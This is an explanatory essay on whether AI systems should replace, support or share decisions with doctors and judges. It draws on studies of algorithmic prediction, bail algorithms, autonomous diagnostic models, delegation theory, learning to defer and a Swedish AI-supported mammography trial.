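The argument depends on how much people's mistakes overlap, and a higher average accuracy doesn't settle it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about hiring. Each firm can do better by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm, but the firms can make worse hires overall once all of them switch.

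In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman stress how shared software affects the person being judged. A job applicant whom one employer rejects for a silly reason can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same software, they will all reject her for that reason.

Having hospitals buy different systems may help less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies.

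Engineers can correct a mistake in a shared AI system everywhere at once, which is much faster than retraining every doctor in a country. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and that is harder if no doctors are reaching different answers.

AI support can also lead many people to make the same mistakes. If every emergency doctor reads the same system's suggestions before examining a patient, their mistakes will start to resemble one another. Leaving decisions to people protects against identical errors only to the extent that they keep thinking independently of the advice.

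### If the system were always more accurate

If a system were more accurate than doctors for every kind of patient, whether or not the doctors had its advice, the argument that doctors know their patients would be much weaker, because whatever they knew and the system didn't would no longer lead to better decisions. The worry about identical errors would shrink too, but it would remain until the system's errors were very rare or easy to catch.

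The arguments about responsibility and about being heard would hold even if people decided less well than AI, since neither depends on people deciding better. But they would not necessarily outweigh the harm from worse decisions. If doctors miss 200 of every 1,000 torn aortas and the system misses 100, relying on the doctors means 100 more missed tears. It is hard to believe that most patients would accept that risk so that someone could answer for the result. Defendants might feel differently about a prison sentence, because being treated justly is a large part of what they want from the decision.

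Letting a person decide sacrifices no accuracy when there is no right answer, such as when two patients have equal claims to a scanner. In diagnosis, however, a person may miss something that a more accurate system would catch. The moral arguments for human decisions are therefore most persuasive for choices without a right answer and least persuasive for diagnosis.

If the right to a human decision belongs to the patient, she can give it up, and a hospital could offer her the choice. Requiring a doctor to always decide would take that choice away, so the rule needs further justification, such as protecting patients who can't judge how good a system is.

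### What patients and the public want

In a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Ana Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary medical visits in which AI helped to diagnose a rash. Wighton (2026) explains in *Medical AI* that each visit combined six features, which the researchers varied at random, and that each person compared six pairs of visits, producing 36,000 observations. In a *conjoint survey* like this one, researchers infer what people value from how much each feature changes their choices, rather than asking them directly.

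| Change to the visit | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 33 |
| AI as good as a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 25 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | 19 |
| A clinician oversees the AI | 18 |
| Training data represent the US population, instead of no information | 12 |
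| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | 11 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | 11 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 8 |

In the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, a clinician's presence increased people's preference for a medical AI by 18.4 points, and better AI performance increased it by up to 32.5. But the larger figure starts from an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly use. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's adds only about 14 points, less than adding a clinician does. If the effects simply add up, people would slightly prefer an AI at a general practitioner's level with a clinician present to a better-than-specialist AI without one.

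The survey concerned a rash, and people might choose differently if they had chest pain. Every visit also involved AI, so the results don't show how many people would rather see a doctor who didn't use AI.

According to Psychiatric Times, the American College of Physicians' ethics paper cites survey data in which nearly 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI in their care. The College uses this figure to argue for caution and openness. But it counts against AI support as well as replacement, because these people objected to doctors who use AI.

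Willingness to let AI take on human roles varies widely between countries. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries. People were less willing to accept AI as a doctor than as a teacher, mental health adviser or companion. Willingness still differed between countries by nearly 30 percentage points after adjusting for personal traits such as optimism and anxiety. Trust in online information was the best predictor of willingness. The answers date from the summer of 2023, when few people had much experience of capable AI, so they may be out of date.

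Nicholson Price, a law professor who worked on the US survey, doubts that hospitals can always supply what patients want. He warns them against assuming that clinicians will be available, or have the time, training or skill, to oversee AI at every visit. The survey defined oversight as a clinician reviewing the AI's recommendations and changing or rejecting them where necessary. A patient who chose a visit with this oversight would not get it from a doctor with thirty orders to approve.

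## The case for letting the system decide

If hospitals can't find enough clinicians to oversee AI properly, they could let it work without oversight. Supporters of replacement also expect the system to make better decisions than the clinician would. Psychologists were having this argument in the 1950s about formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

### Formulas and experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which professionals and a statistical formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as which students would fail a course or which prisoners would break parole. The formula did at least as well as the professionals in all of them, with one possible exception.

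Grove and Meehl later defined the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person combines the facts by thinking about them, sometimes after talking to colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines them.

Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average. It was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than beginners did. Clinicians also did worse relative to the formulas when the data included an interview, which is some evidence against the view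 that talking to the patient gives a doctor the advantage.

Even crude formulas can make better predictions than people. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes described a study in which people predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from facts such as test scores. The average judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. A formula that gave every fact the same weight reached 0.60. A formula fitted to imitate the judges' predictions also did better than the average judge, reaching 0.50.

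Dawes's explanation is that people know roughly what matters but don't weigh it consistently. A judge might give test scores a lot of weight in the morning and less after lunch, or after reading about a student who did well despite poor scores. The copy keeps the judge's usual weights and drops the variation. If everything the copy dropped was random, more than half of the variation in the Illinois judges' predictions was random. The rare broken-leg cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks, evidently didn't make up for the inconsistency.

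Psychologists call the random part *noise*. For repeated judgements of the same case,

average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is how far the judgements are from the truth on average and noise is their standard deviation. Suppose doctors' estimates of a patient's chance of a torn aorta are right on average but typically vary by 10 percentage points. Their average squared error is 100. A system that always overestimates the chance by 5 points has an error of only 25, although it is wrong every time.

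Averaging four doctors' independent estimates would also reduce the error to 25 (10² ÷ 4). So noise is a reason not to rely on one person's opinion, and a machine is only one of the remedies. It is by far the cheapest, though, since few hospitals could spare four doctors for each patient with chest pain.

Courts are noisy too. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average prison term was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of nearly four years on the same case. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan points out that even the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day.

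### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

A judge at a bail hearing decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court, which made it unusually close to a pure prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict this risk from the records of several hundred thousand arrests in New York City.

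Researchers can't easily tell whether such an algorithm beats the judges, because they can see only how released defendants behaved. This is known as the *selective labels* problem. If the algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have come back for trial. Researchers can't safely assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, since the judge may have jailed him for something the record omits, such as a threat he made in court.

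Researchers can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by using the differences between judges. Some judges release many more defendants than others, although the courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss their court date. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss it. The algorithm then picks the 10 riskiest of those 90 to jail, leaving 80 released. The researchers know what those 80 did because the lenient judge released all of them. If only 12 missed their court date, the algorithm would have jailed as many people as the strict judge, with two fewer missed court dates.

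In a simulation of the whole system, the algorithm could either reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because they also rely on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and that more than half of those released missed court. As in Dawes's study, a model that imitated the judges did better than the judges.

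Judges may have aims other than preventing missed court dates. A judge who releases a risky defendant to keep the defendant's children out of care has not necessarily made a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing. However, they tested it only in a simulation using old records.

### Emanuel's argument for autonomous medical AI

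Meehl's formulas could only combine facts that somebody had already collected. A language model can also question the patient, choose tests and propose a treatment, and this allows supporters of replacement to make a much broader claim. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the *JAMA* article of August 2026, Emanuel and his co-authors argue as follows:

1. AI already equals or beats physicians at five cognitive tasks.
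2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it lose skills.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also better than physicians working with AI.
4. For those tasks, keeping a physician in charge will therefore make care worse.

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. The main results they cite for the first step are in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

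| Task | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | 159 simulated consultations with AMIE, a Google system | Favourable ratings for taking a medical history: AI 85%, physicians 50% |
| Diagnosis | 377 complex cases given to OpenAI's o3; physicians saw 302 of them | Correct diagnosis ranked first: AI 60%, physicians 15.9% |
| Choosing tests | 56 difficult cases given to Microsoft's MAI-DxO | AI correct about four times as often, with 19% lower test costs |
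| Choosing treatment | Simulated consultations with AMIE | Appropriate treatment: AI 90%, physicians 37% |
| Managing chronic disease | Randomized trial in type 2 diabetes | Median time to the best insulin dose: AI 15 days, physicians more than 56 |

Only the insulin trial involved real patients, and it had just 32. The voice assistant applied dosing rules that a doctor had chosen. It checked in every day, whereas patients usually had to wait for an appointment before a doctor changed their dose. The trial is good evidence that software can make routine dose adjustments faster, but it hardly tests whether AI has better clinical judgement.

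The second step seems right about AI, given how much models have improved since 2024. Evidence that doctors lose skills is thinner. Emanuel and his co-authors cite the example of endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies.

The third step moves from comparing AI with doctors to arguing against having doctors supervise it. It rests partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, and partly on arithmetic. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Emanuel's example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. In 1,000 cases it makes one mistake, and a supervising doctor has 999 opportunities to overrule a correct answer. A doctor who always caught the mistake but wrongly overruled one correct answer in 300 would remove one error and add about three. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the AI being extremely accurate, and none of the results in the table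 comes close to 99.9%.

Emanuel and his co-authors also point to chess, where people and computers working together were the best players for some years, until computers alone overtook them. But a medical system, unlike a chess program, doesn't start with all the relevant information. It has to ask patients, who may forget some of it.

They make an exception for radiology, where they think collaboration still works best because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. This is consistent with the third step, which applies only once the AI is better. So they aren't proposing to hand over all of medicine at once, and a hospital could accept their argument for insulin doses but reject it for X-rays.

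### Interests and contrary evidence

Two of the four authors would benefit commercially if people accepted the argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla also disclosed an investment in a primary-care company, co-founded by his son, in which doctors supervise AI assistants. These interests don't make the argument wrong, just as doctors' interest in keeping their jobs doesn't make the AMA wrong, but they are a reason to look carefully at which studies the article relies on.

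Takita and colleagues (2025) pooled 83 studies and found no clear overall difference between AI and physicians in diagnosis. According to epocrates, Emanuel and his co-authors set this result aside because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair reason to think the result understates current AI's ability. Their own favourable evidence also comes from outdated models, such as GPT-4 and o3, but since newer models have generally improved, it probably understates the case for AI too. A bigger problem, which better models don't solve, is that nearly all the studies on both sides used written or simulated cases.

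Ranji's reply, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, draws on the history of attempts to improve hospitals, which often got better at easily measured tasks, such as following a guideline, without patients doing any better. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which an AI tool improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The trial tested AI that advised clinicians, so Emanuel could reply that the clinicians kept the AI from helping patients more. But it does show that performance on medical tasks can improve without making patients healthier. The cardiologist Eric Topol similarly objected that AI's superiority "remains unproven" without studies of real-world medicine.

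Another objection is that patients need human contact. Prasad, a cancer doctor who finds the *JAMA* argument plausible, answers that this contact doesn't have to come from an oncologist. He guesses that oncologists spend about 5% of their week on long conversations about the end of life. He imagines that proponents of the *JAMA* argument would prefer an AI system together with a local nurse, chosen for her bedside manner, who visits the patient at home. That might well suit many patients, and it shows that a system could replace a doctor's decisions without depriving patients of human contact.

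### Two studies in *Science*

In 2026, *Science* published two of the best comparisons of AI with doctors. In the first, a Boston emergency-room study, o1 outperformed two physicians at triage. It scored 67% and the better physician scored 55%, a difference of nine patients out of 76.

In the 2024 version of the study, Brodeur and colleagues checked the scoring by asking the reviewers to guess whether a person or an AI had written each list of diagnoses. The reviewers answered "can't tell" more than four times out of five. The study also followed each case through three stages. o1's lead over the better physician was largest at triage, when the least information was available. It was 11 percentage points at that stage, but only 4 points by admission to hospital, at 79.7% to 75.9%.

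This could support using AI for triage, but neither o1 nor the two physicians met any of the patients. They all gave second opinions based on records that bedside nurses and doctors had written. Not seeing the patients probably hurt the physicians' performance more than o1's, since a doctor can learn from a patient's face and o1 was working only with text.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to request the information it uses to make a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to poor-value tests, and a fifth checks the others' work. Together they decide whether to ask a question, order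 a test or give a diagnosis.

The team tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second AI system has the full case file and releases more information only when the doctor or AI being tested asks a question or requests a test. If the file doesn't include a test, this system generates a plausible result, because a missing result would suggest that the test was unnecessary. A third system compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

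In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the five roles, OpenAI's o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the roles, the same model considered poisons in the hospital from the start and asked the man whether he had swallowed any sanitizer. He admitted it, and a few tests confirmed the diagnosis for a total of $795.

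Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, though. On its own, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, and adding the five roles raised this to 81.9% while reducing the cost.

In the 2025 version of the study, the physicians were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not search the internet, because they might have found the published cases, and they got only 20% right. The October 2026 version in *Science* gave doctors a better chance. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results:

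| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Complex, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The AI's advantage shrinks as the comparison becomes fairer and more ordinary, but a gap of 33 points on typical emergency cases is still very large. No specialists took part, and in practice a generalist would refer most of the complex cases to a specialist. A team of specialists would presumably have done much better than 36%, though perhaps not at the same speed or cost.

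The complex cases included no healthy patients, so the 2025 study could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that wasn't there. The simulated patients also answered in clear clinical language and never got worse while waiting for a result. Nori and colleagues counted the dollar cost of each test, but not the pain, risk or delay it would cause. A system trained to do well under these conditions might order a slow test for a patient who needed treatment at once.

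Studies closer to ordinary care also have problems. Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) compared AI recommendations with those of doctors in 461 online urgent-care visits, and reviewers rated 77% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the doctors'. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the visits concerned simple complaints and that the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. It also points out that the AI wasn't confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases, so someone else would have to decide those.

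### Where no expert is available

All these studies compare AI with an available doctor. In a small hospital with no doctor at night, the choice may be between a system's decision now and a doctor's decision tomorrow.

Suppose a doctor would make the right decision for 90% of patients but can see only 40% of them in time. Then 36 patients out of 100 get the right decision when they need it. A system that is right only 75% of the time but can see everyone in time would make the right decision for 75. Far more patients would benefit from the system, even though it is less accurate than the doctor.

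Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a trial that shows how large this effect can be. Diabetes can damage the eyes, so patients need regular eye examinations. They divided 164 young people with diabetes into two groups. One group received the usual referral to an eye specialist, and only 22% had the examination within six months. In the other group, everyone was examined, because staff photographed their eyes during a visit to the diabetes clinic and software gave a result on the spot without a doctor reviewing the pictures. With so many more patients examined, the software could have been much less accurate than a specialist and still have found more disease.

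The access argument also counters the criticism that the Microsoft study unfairly compared MAI-DxO with a lone generalist. Although that comparison is unfair to a Boston teaching hospital, it is reasonable for a rural clinic with no specialist within a day's travel. Nori and colleagues themselves suggest that remote and poorly resourced clinics might gain the most.

Robert Wachter has predicted that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class", below care from physicians who use AI. Even if he is right, a patient who would otherwise see nobody could be better off with it. But governments might treat a cheap system as a reason to stop training doctors for poor areas. A wrong decision can also be worse than no decision, as it would be if the rural hospital's system gave a blood thinner to a man with a torn aorta.

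Poor access to experts justifies replacing human judgement only where there is nobody for the AI to support. A nurse or a doctor on the telephone is often available, and the AI could advise them. The argument is stronger for screening and routine adjustments, which people mostly go without because experts are busy, than for a well-staffed emergency room.

### When higher accuracy would justify replacement

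A system can be more accurate than a doctor and still do more harm. Suppose 1,000 people come in with chest pain, 10 of them have a torn aorta, and the doctor or the system must decide whom to scan. Suppose also that a scan would find every tear, and that missing a tear does 100 times as much harm as a needless scan.

| Who decides | Tears missed | Needless scans | Correct decisions | Total harm |
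| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 2 | 70 | 92.8% | 270 |
| System | 5 | 40 | 95.5% | 540 |

A system could make fewer mistakes than a doctor but more of the deadly ones, so before replacing the doctor, a hospital would need to know that the system reduces harm. The main results of the *Science* papers don't show whether it does. For the man with chest pain, the measure that matters most is how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, such as a torn aorta, appear on the list at triage. Brodeur and colleagues counted these in a separate test on 18 practice cases. A preview version of o1 included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly more than doctors did. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a real advantage.

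The system also has to outperform a doctor who can see its advice, since few hospitals that owned such a system would forbid their doctors to look at it. It would have to do so on patients like the hospital's own, and while collecting the facts itself, because a system that scores well on a nurse's careful notes may do worse when it has to get the facts from a confused patient. The decision must also have a right answer, and the order in which patients are scanned may not have one.

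Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That will show whether it can get the facts from real people. To find out whether patients do better when the system decides, researchers would have to let it decide for some of them. According to Southwick, Emanuel complains that too few such trials happen because nobody has settled who would approve the systems, pay for the care they provide or be liable for their mistakes.

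## The case for dividing decisions between people and systems

Few people on either side want to leave every decision to people or every decision to AI. Emanuel and his co-authors think radiologists should keep working with AI for now, and the American College of Physicians would let AI make a few simple, low-risk decisions alone. For people who hold the third position, the main question is how to divide the decisions. Some would divide them by type, with a system adjusting insulin doses and doctors deciding about surgery. Others would divide them case by case, so two patients with the same complaint might go to different decision-makers.

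### When it makes sense to delegate

People already hand decisions to others who don't quite share their aims. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a financial adviser whose clients would rather not pay the fees, but pay them because the adviser knows more. In their theory, someone deciding whether to delegate to an AI system should consider three things:

- *Accuracy* is how well the system's beliefs fit the facts. If it gives each patient in a group a 10% chance of a torn aorta, about 10% of them should have one.
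- *Value alignment* is how closely the system's goals match hers.
- *Reach* is the range of actions open to the system, and so the range of problems it can deal with. Software that checks diabetic patients' eyes during a clinic visit reaches people who would never have got to a specialist.

Suppose first that a doctor and a system want the same things and face the same patients. By a theorem that Kevin Dorst and others proved in 2021, she should be willing to hand over every possible decision if, and only if, she *totally trusts* the system:

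E_D[*X* | E_S(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every option *X* and every number *t*.

E_S(*X*) is the system's expected value for option *X*. The left side is the value the doctor would expect from *X* if she learned that the system's figure was at least *t*. So whenever the system's figure for an option is at least a certain amount, learning this has to convince her that the option is worth at least that much.

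Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with two possible states of the world. In hospital terms, the man with chest pain has either a torn aorta or a heart attack, and the doctor thinks the two are equally likely. Treating the right condition is worth 1 and treating the wrong one is worth −1, so either treatment is worth 0 to her on average. The system has better information. It will estimate the chance of a tear at 80% if the aorta is torn and at 10% if the man is having a heart attack.

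| True condition | Value the system expects from treating a tear | Value it expects from treating a heart attack | System's choice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torn aorta | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | Treat a tear | 1 |
| Heart attack | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | Treat a heart attack | 1 |

The doctor gets 1 in both states if she delegates, compared with an average of 0 if she decides herself. Delegating is better here even if the system is uncertain, because its beliefs are closer to the truth than hers in both states.

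Changing one number can remove the doctor's reason to trust the system. Suppose the system put the chance of a tear at 60% when the man was having a heart attack. Treating a tear is worth 1 if he has one and −1.2 if he doesn't, and waiting is worth 0. By the system's estimates, treatment would be worth at least 0.12 (0.6 − 0.4 × 1.2) whether he had a tear or a heart attack, so the system would always recommend it. By the doctor's estimate, treatment is worth −0.1 (0.5 − 0.5 × 1.2), so she would wait. The system's recommendation wouldn't change her mind, because it would be the same in both cases. She should keep this decision, although she could hand over others.

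Total trust is not enough if the system may have different goals. Let *u* be the value that the doctor gives an outcome, *v* the value that the system gives it, and *K* a full description of what the system believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues prove that handing over every decision is then rational only if, for any two actions *a* and *b*,

if E_D[*u*(*a*) | *K*] > E_D[*u*(*b*) | *K*], then E_S[*v*(*a*)] > E_S[*v*(*b*)].

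So if she knew the system's beliefs and goals exactly, it would have to rank *a* above *b* whenever she did. A system that gave slightly more weight than she does to the cost of a scan would fail, because the difference would change the decision for at least one possible patient.

The condition is this strict because it covers every decision. Another of the paper's examples shows that handing over one kind of decision is much easier to justify. Alice can open a box or leave it shut. It contains a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. She would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so she leaves it shut. Bob can look into a different box first, which rules out one of the four amounts. But Bob cares about the square root of each amount, so for him losing $400 is only twice as bad as gaining $100 is good.

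| Amount Bob rules out | Bob's choice | Alice's average result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −$400 | Opens the box | $117 |
| $25 | Opens the box | −$25 |
| $100 | Leaves it | $0 |
| $225 | Leaves it | $0 |

Alice gains about $23 on average by letting Bob decide. In the second row, his different values lead him to open a box she would have left shut, which costs her about $6 on average, but his extra knowledge is worth more than that. Herrmann and colleagues also have Alice pay Bob a $50 fee, which is more than she gains, so the example works only with a smaller fee.

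Having more options can make up for different values in the same way. In another example, Bob thinks exactly as Alice does but can open two good boxes that she can't. This raises the average result from 0.67 to 1.9, so she would still gain if he kept 1 for himself. But a system with more options can also do more damage, since some of the extra options may be terrible.

Both parties in this theory are ideal reasoners, who always follow the rules of probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not have consistent preferences. They argue that if handing over every decision is hard to justify with ideal reasoners, it must be harder with real ones. This is a convincing argument against handing over everything, but it is less reassuring about handing over one kind of decision, because a real system might choose sensibly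 for a hundred patients and strangely for the next.

### Sending each case to whoever is more likely to be right

Computer scientists have studied how to divide decisions case by case. In an older method called *rejection learning*, a model hands off any case in which its confidence is too low. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that this ignores how well the next decision-maker would handle the case. A model might be bad at recognizing melanomas that lack the usual dark pigment, but if the doctor is even worse at it, the model should keep the case. They proposed *learning to defer*, in which the model also uses a person's past decisions to learn which kinds of cases she handles well or badly.

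Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for when all mistakes are equally bad. If *x* is the data that the system has about a case, the case should go to the person when

P(person is right | *x*) ≥ P(system's best answer is right | *x*).

The left side is an average over all the cases that look the same to the system, so the rule can account for private information that the system doesn't have. If doctors do well with a certain kind of patient because they ask a question that isn't on any form, their record with those patients will reflect the benefit.

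Suppose a hospital uses this rule for three invented patients, and takes the system's stated confidence as its chance of being right.

| Patient | System's stated confidence | System's real chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Rule sends the case to | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fainting | 65% | 65% | 80% | Doctor | Doctor |
| Melanoma without pigment | 60% | 60% | 45% | System | System |
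| Chest pain | 80% | 60% | 70% | System | Doctor |

Rejection learning with a 75% threshold would have sent the melanoma to the doctor, who is more likely than the system to get it wrong. With chest pain, the system is overconfident and keeps a case it should have passed to the doctor. For every 100 such patients, this overconfidence leads to 10 extra mistakes. Better calibration would help, but *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a model can still be confidently wrong about a particular case.

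Mozannar and Sontag's general version weighs mistakes by their severity, so it can send a case to a doctor who makes more mistakes than the system but fewer deadly ones. They also recommend training the model together with the rule that assigns cases. A small model trained to handle every patient may handle none of them well. If the doctor is excellent with one group, training can focus on the others.

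Madras and colleagues thought deferral could make decisions fairer. If a doctor's judgements are biased against some group of patients, a less biased system could defer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor. Those patients might then get more accurate decisions, but they would also see a doctor less often than other people and could reasonably resent it.

Both of these papers relied heavily on simulated experts. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested the idea on real people, who had to judge whether statements were true or false. The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's assessment of those statements added almost nothing.

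The AI in that experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026. The best division would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though much smaller than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. In fact-checking, two years of progress removed most of the benefit of dividing the work. However, the participants were untrained and could not question or examine anyone, as a doctor can.

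A hospital can't use the rule to choose whether a person or a system sets the order of the scanner queue, because there may be no right order. It has to assign such decisions on other grounds.

### Dividing a job by role

A hospital can also give the person and the system different parts of a job. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed this for radiology in 2025. They think AI advice has disappointed there partly because radiologists can't tell when to believe it, so they sometimes ignore good suggestions and sometimes accept bad ones. The Radiological Society of North America describes three arrangements in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*:

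- *AI first*: the system collects the relevant history from the patient's records, and then the radiologist interprets the scan.
- *Doctor first*: the radiologist interprets the scan, and then the system drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- *Case allocation*: the system handles some scans alone, the radiologist handles others, and they share the rest.

A hospital could switch between arrangements. Rajpurkar and Topol imagine a trauma centre that uses the AI-first one for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first one when teaching trainees.

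In both the AI-first and doctor-first approaches, the radiologist still interprets every scan, so both are forms of support. They spare her from weighing the system's opinion against her own, but she still depends on the system's part of the work. If the history it collects leaves out an old report of a widened aorta, she will read the new scan without knowing about the widening. Only case allocation replaces her judgement, because the system might clear normal scans without a radiologist seeing them.

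According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, Rajpurkar and Topol want people and AI to have "complementary yet separate responsibilities". Their article is an editorial and tests none of the three arrangements. An earlier radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar gives some support to case allocation. They concluded that, unless people get better at using AI advice, most cases should go either to a person or to AI, and rarely to a person with AI advice. Since Rajpurkar worked on both, the experiment is not independent support, though it may well have helped persuade him.

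### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on dividing medical work comes from breast screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, which finds more cancers than a single reading but takes a lot of time from radiologists, who are scarce. The randomized trial MASAI used AI to choose which scans needed a second reader.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists read these scans first without the marks and then with them. They were told to call back every woman whose scan was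 in the riskiest 1%, unless the alarm was obviously false. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The detection rates and reading counts below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

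| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, without raising more false alarms. The trial tested whether AI would increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't establish that interval cancers fell.

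The higher detection rate is hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would presumably have appeared more than two years later. Some may never have harmed the women who had them, and treating those cancers does harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial's analyses didn't measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also introduced the sorting and the marks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

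In the mammography screening study, at least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. It only determined how much human attention each scan got. Gommers says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the study does not support replacing professionals with AI.

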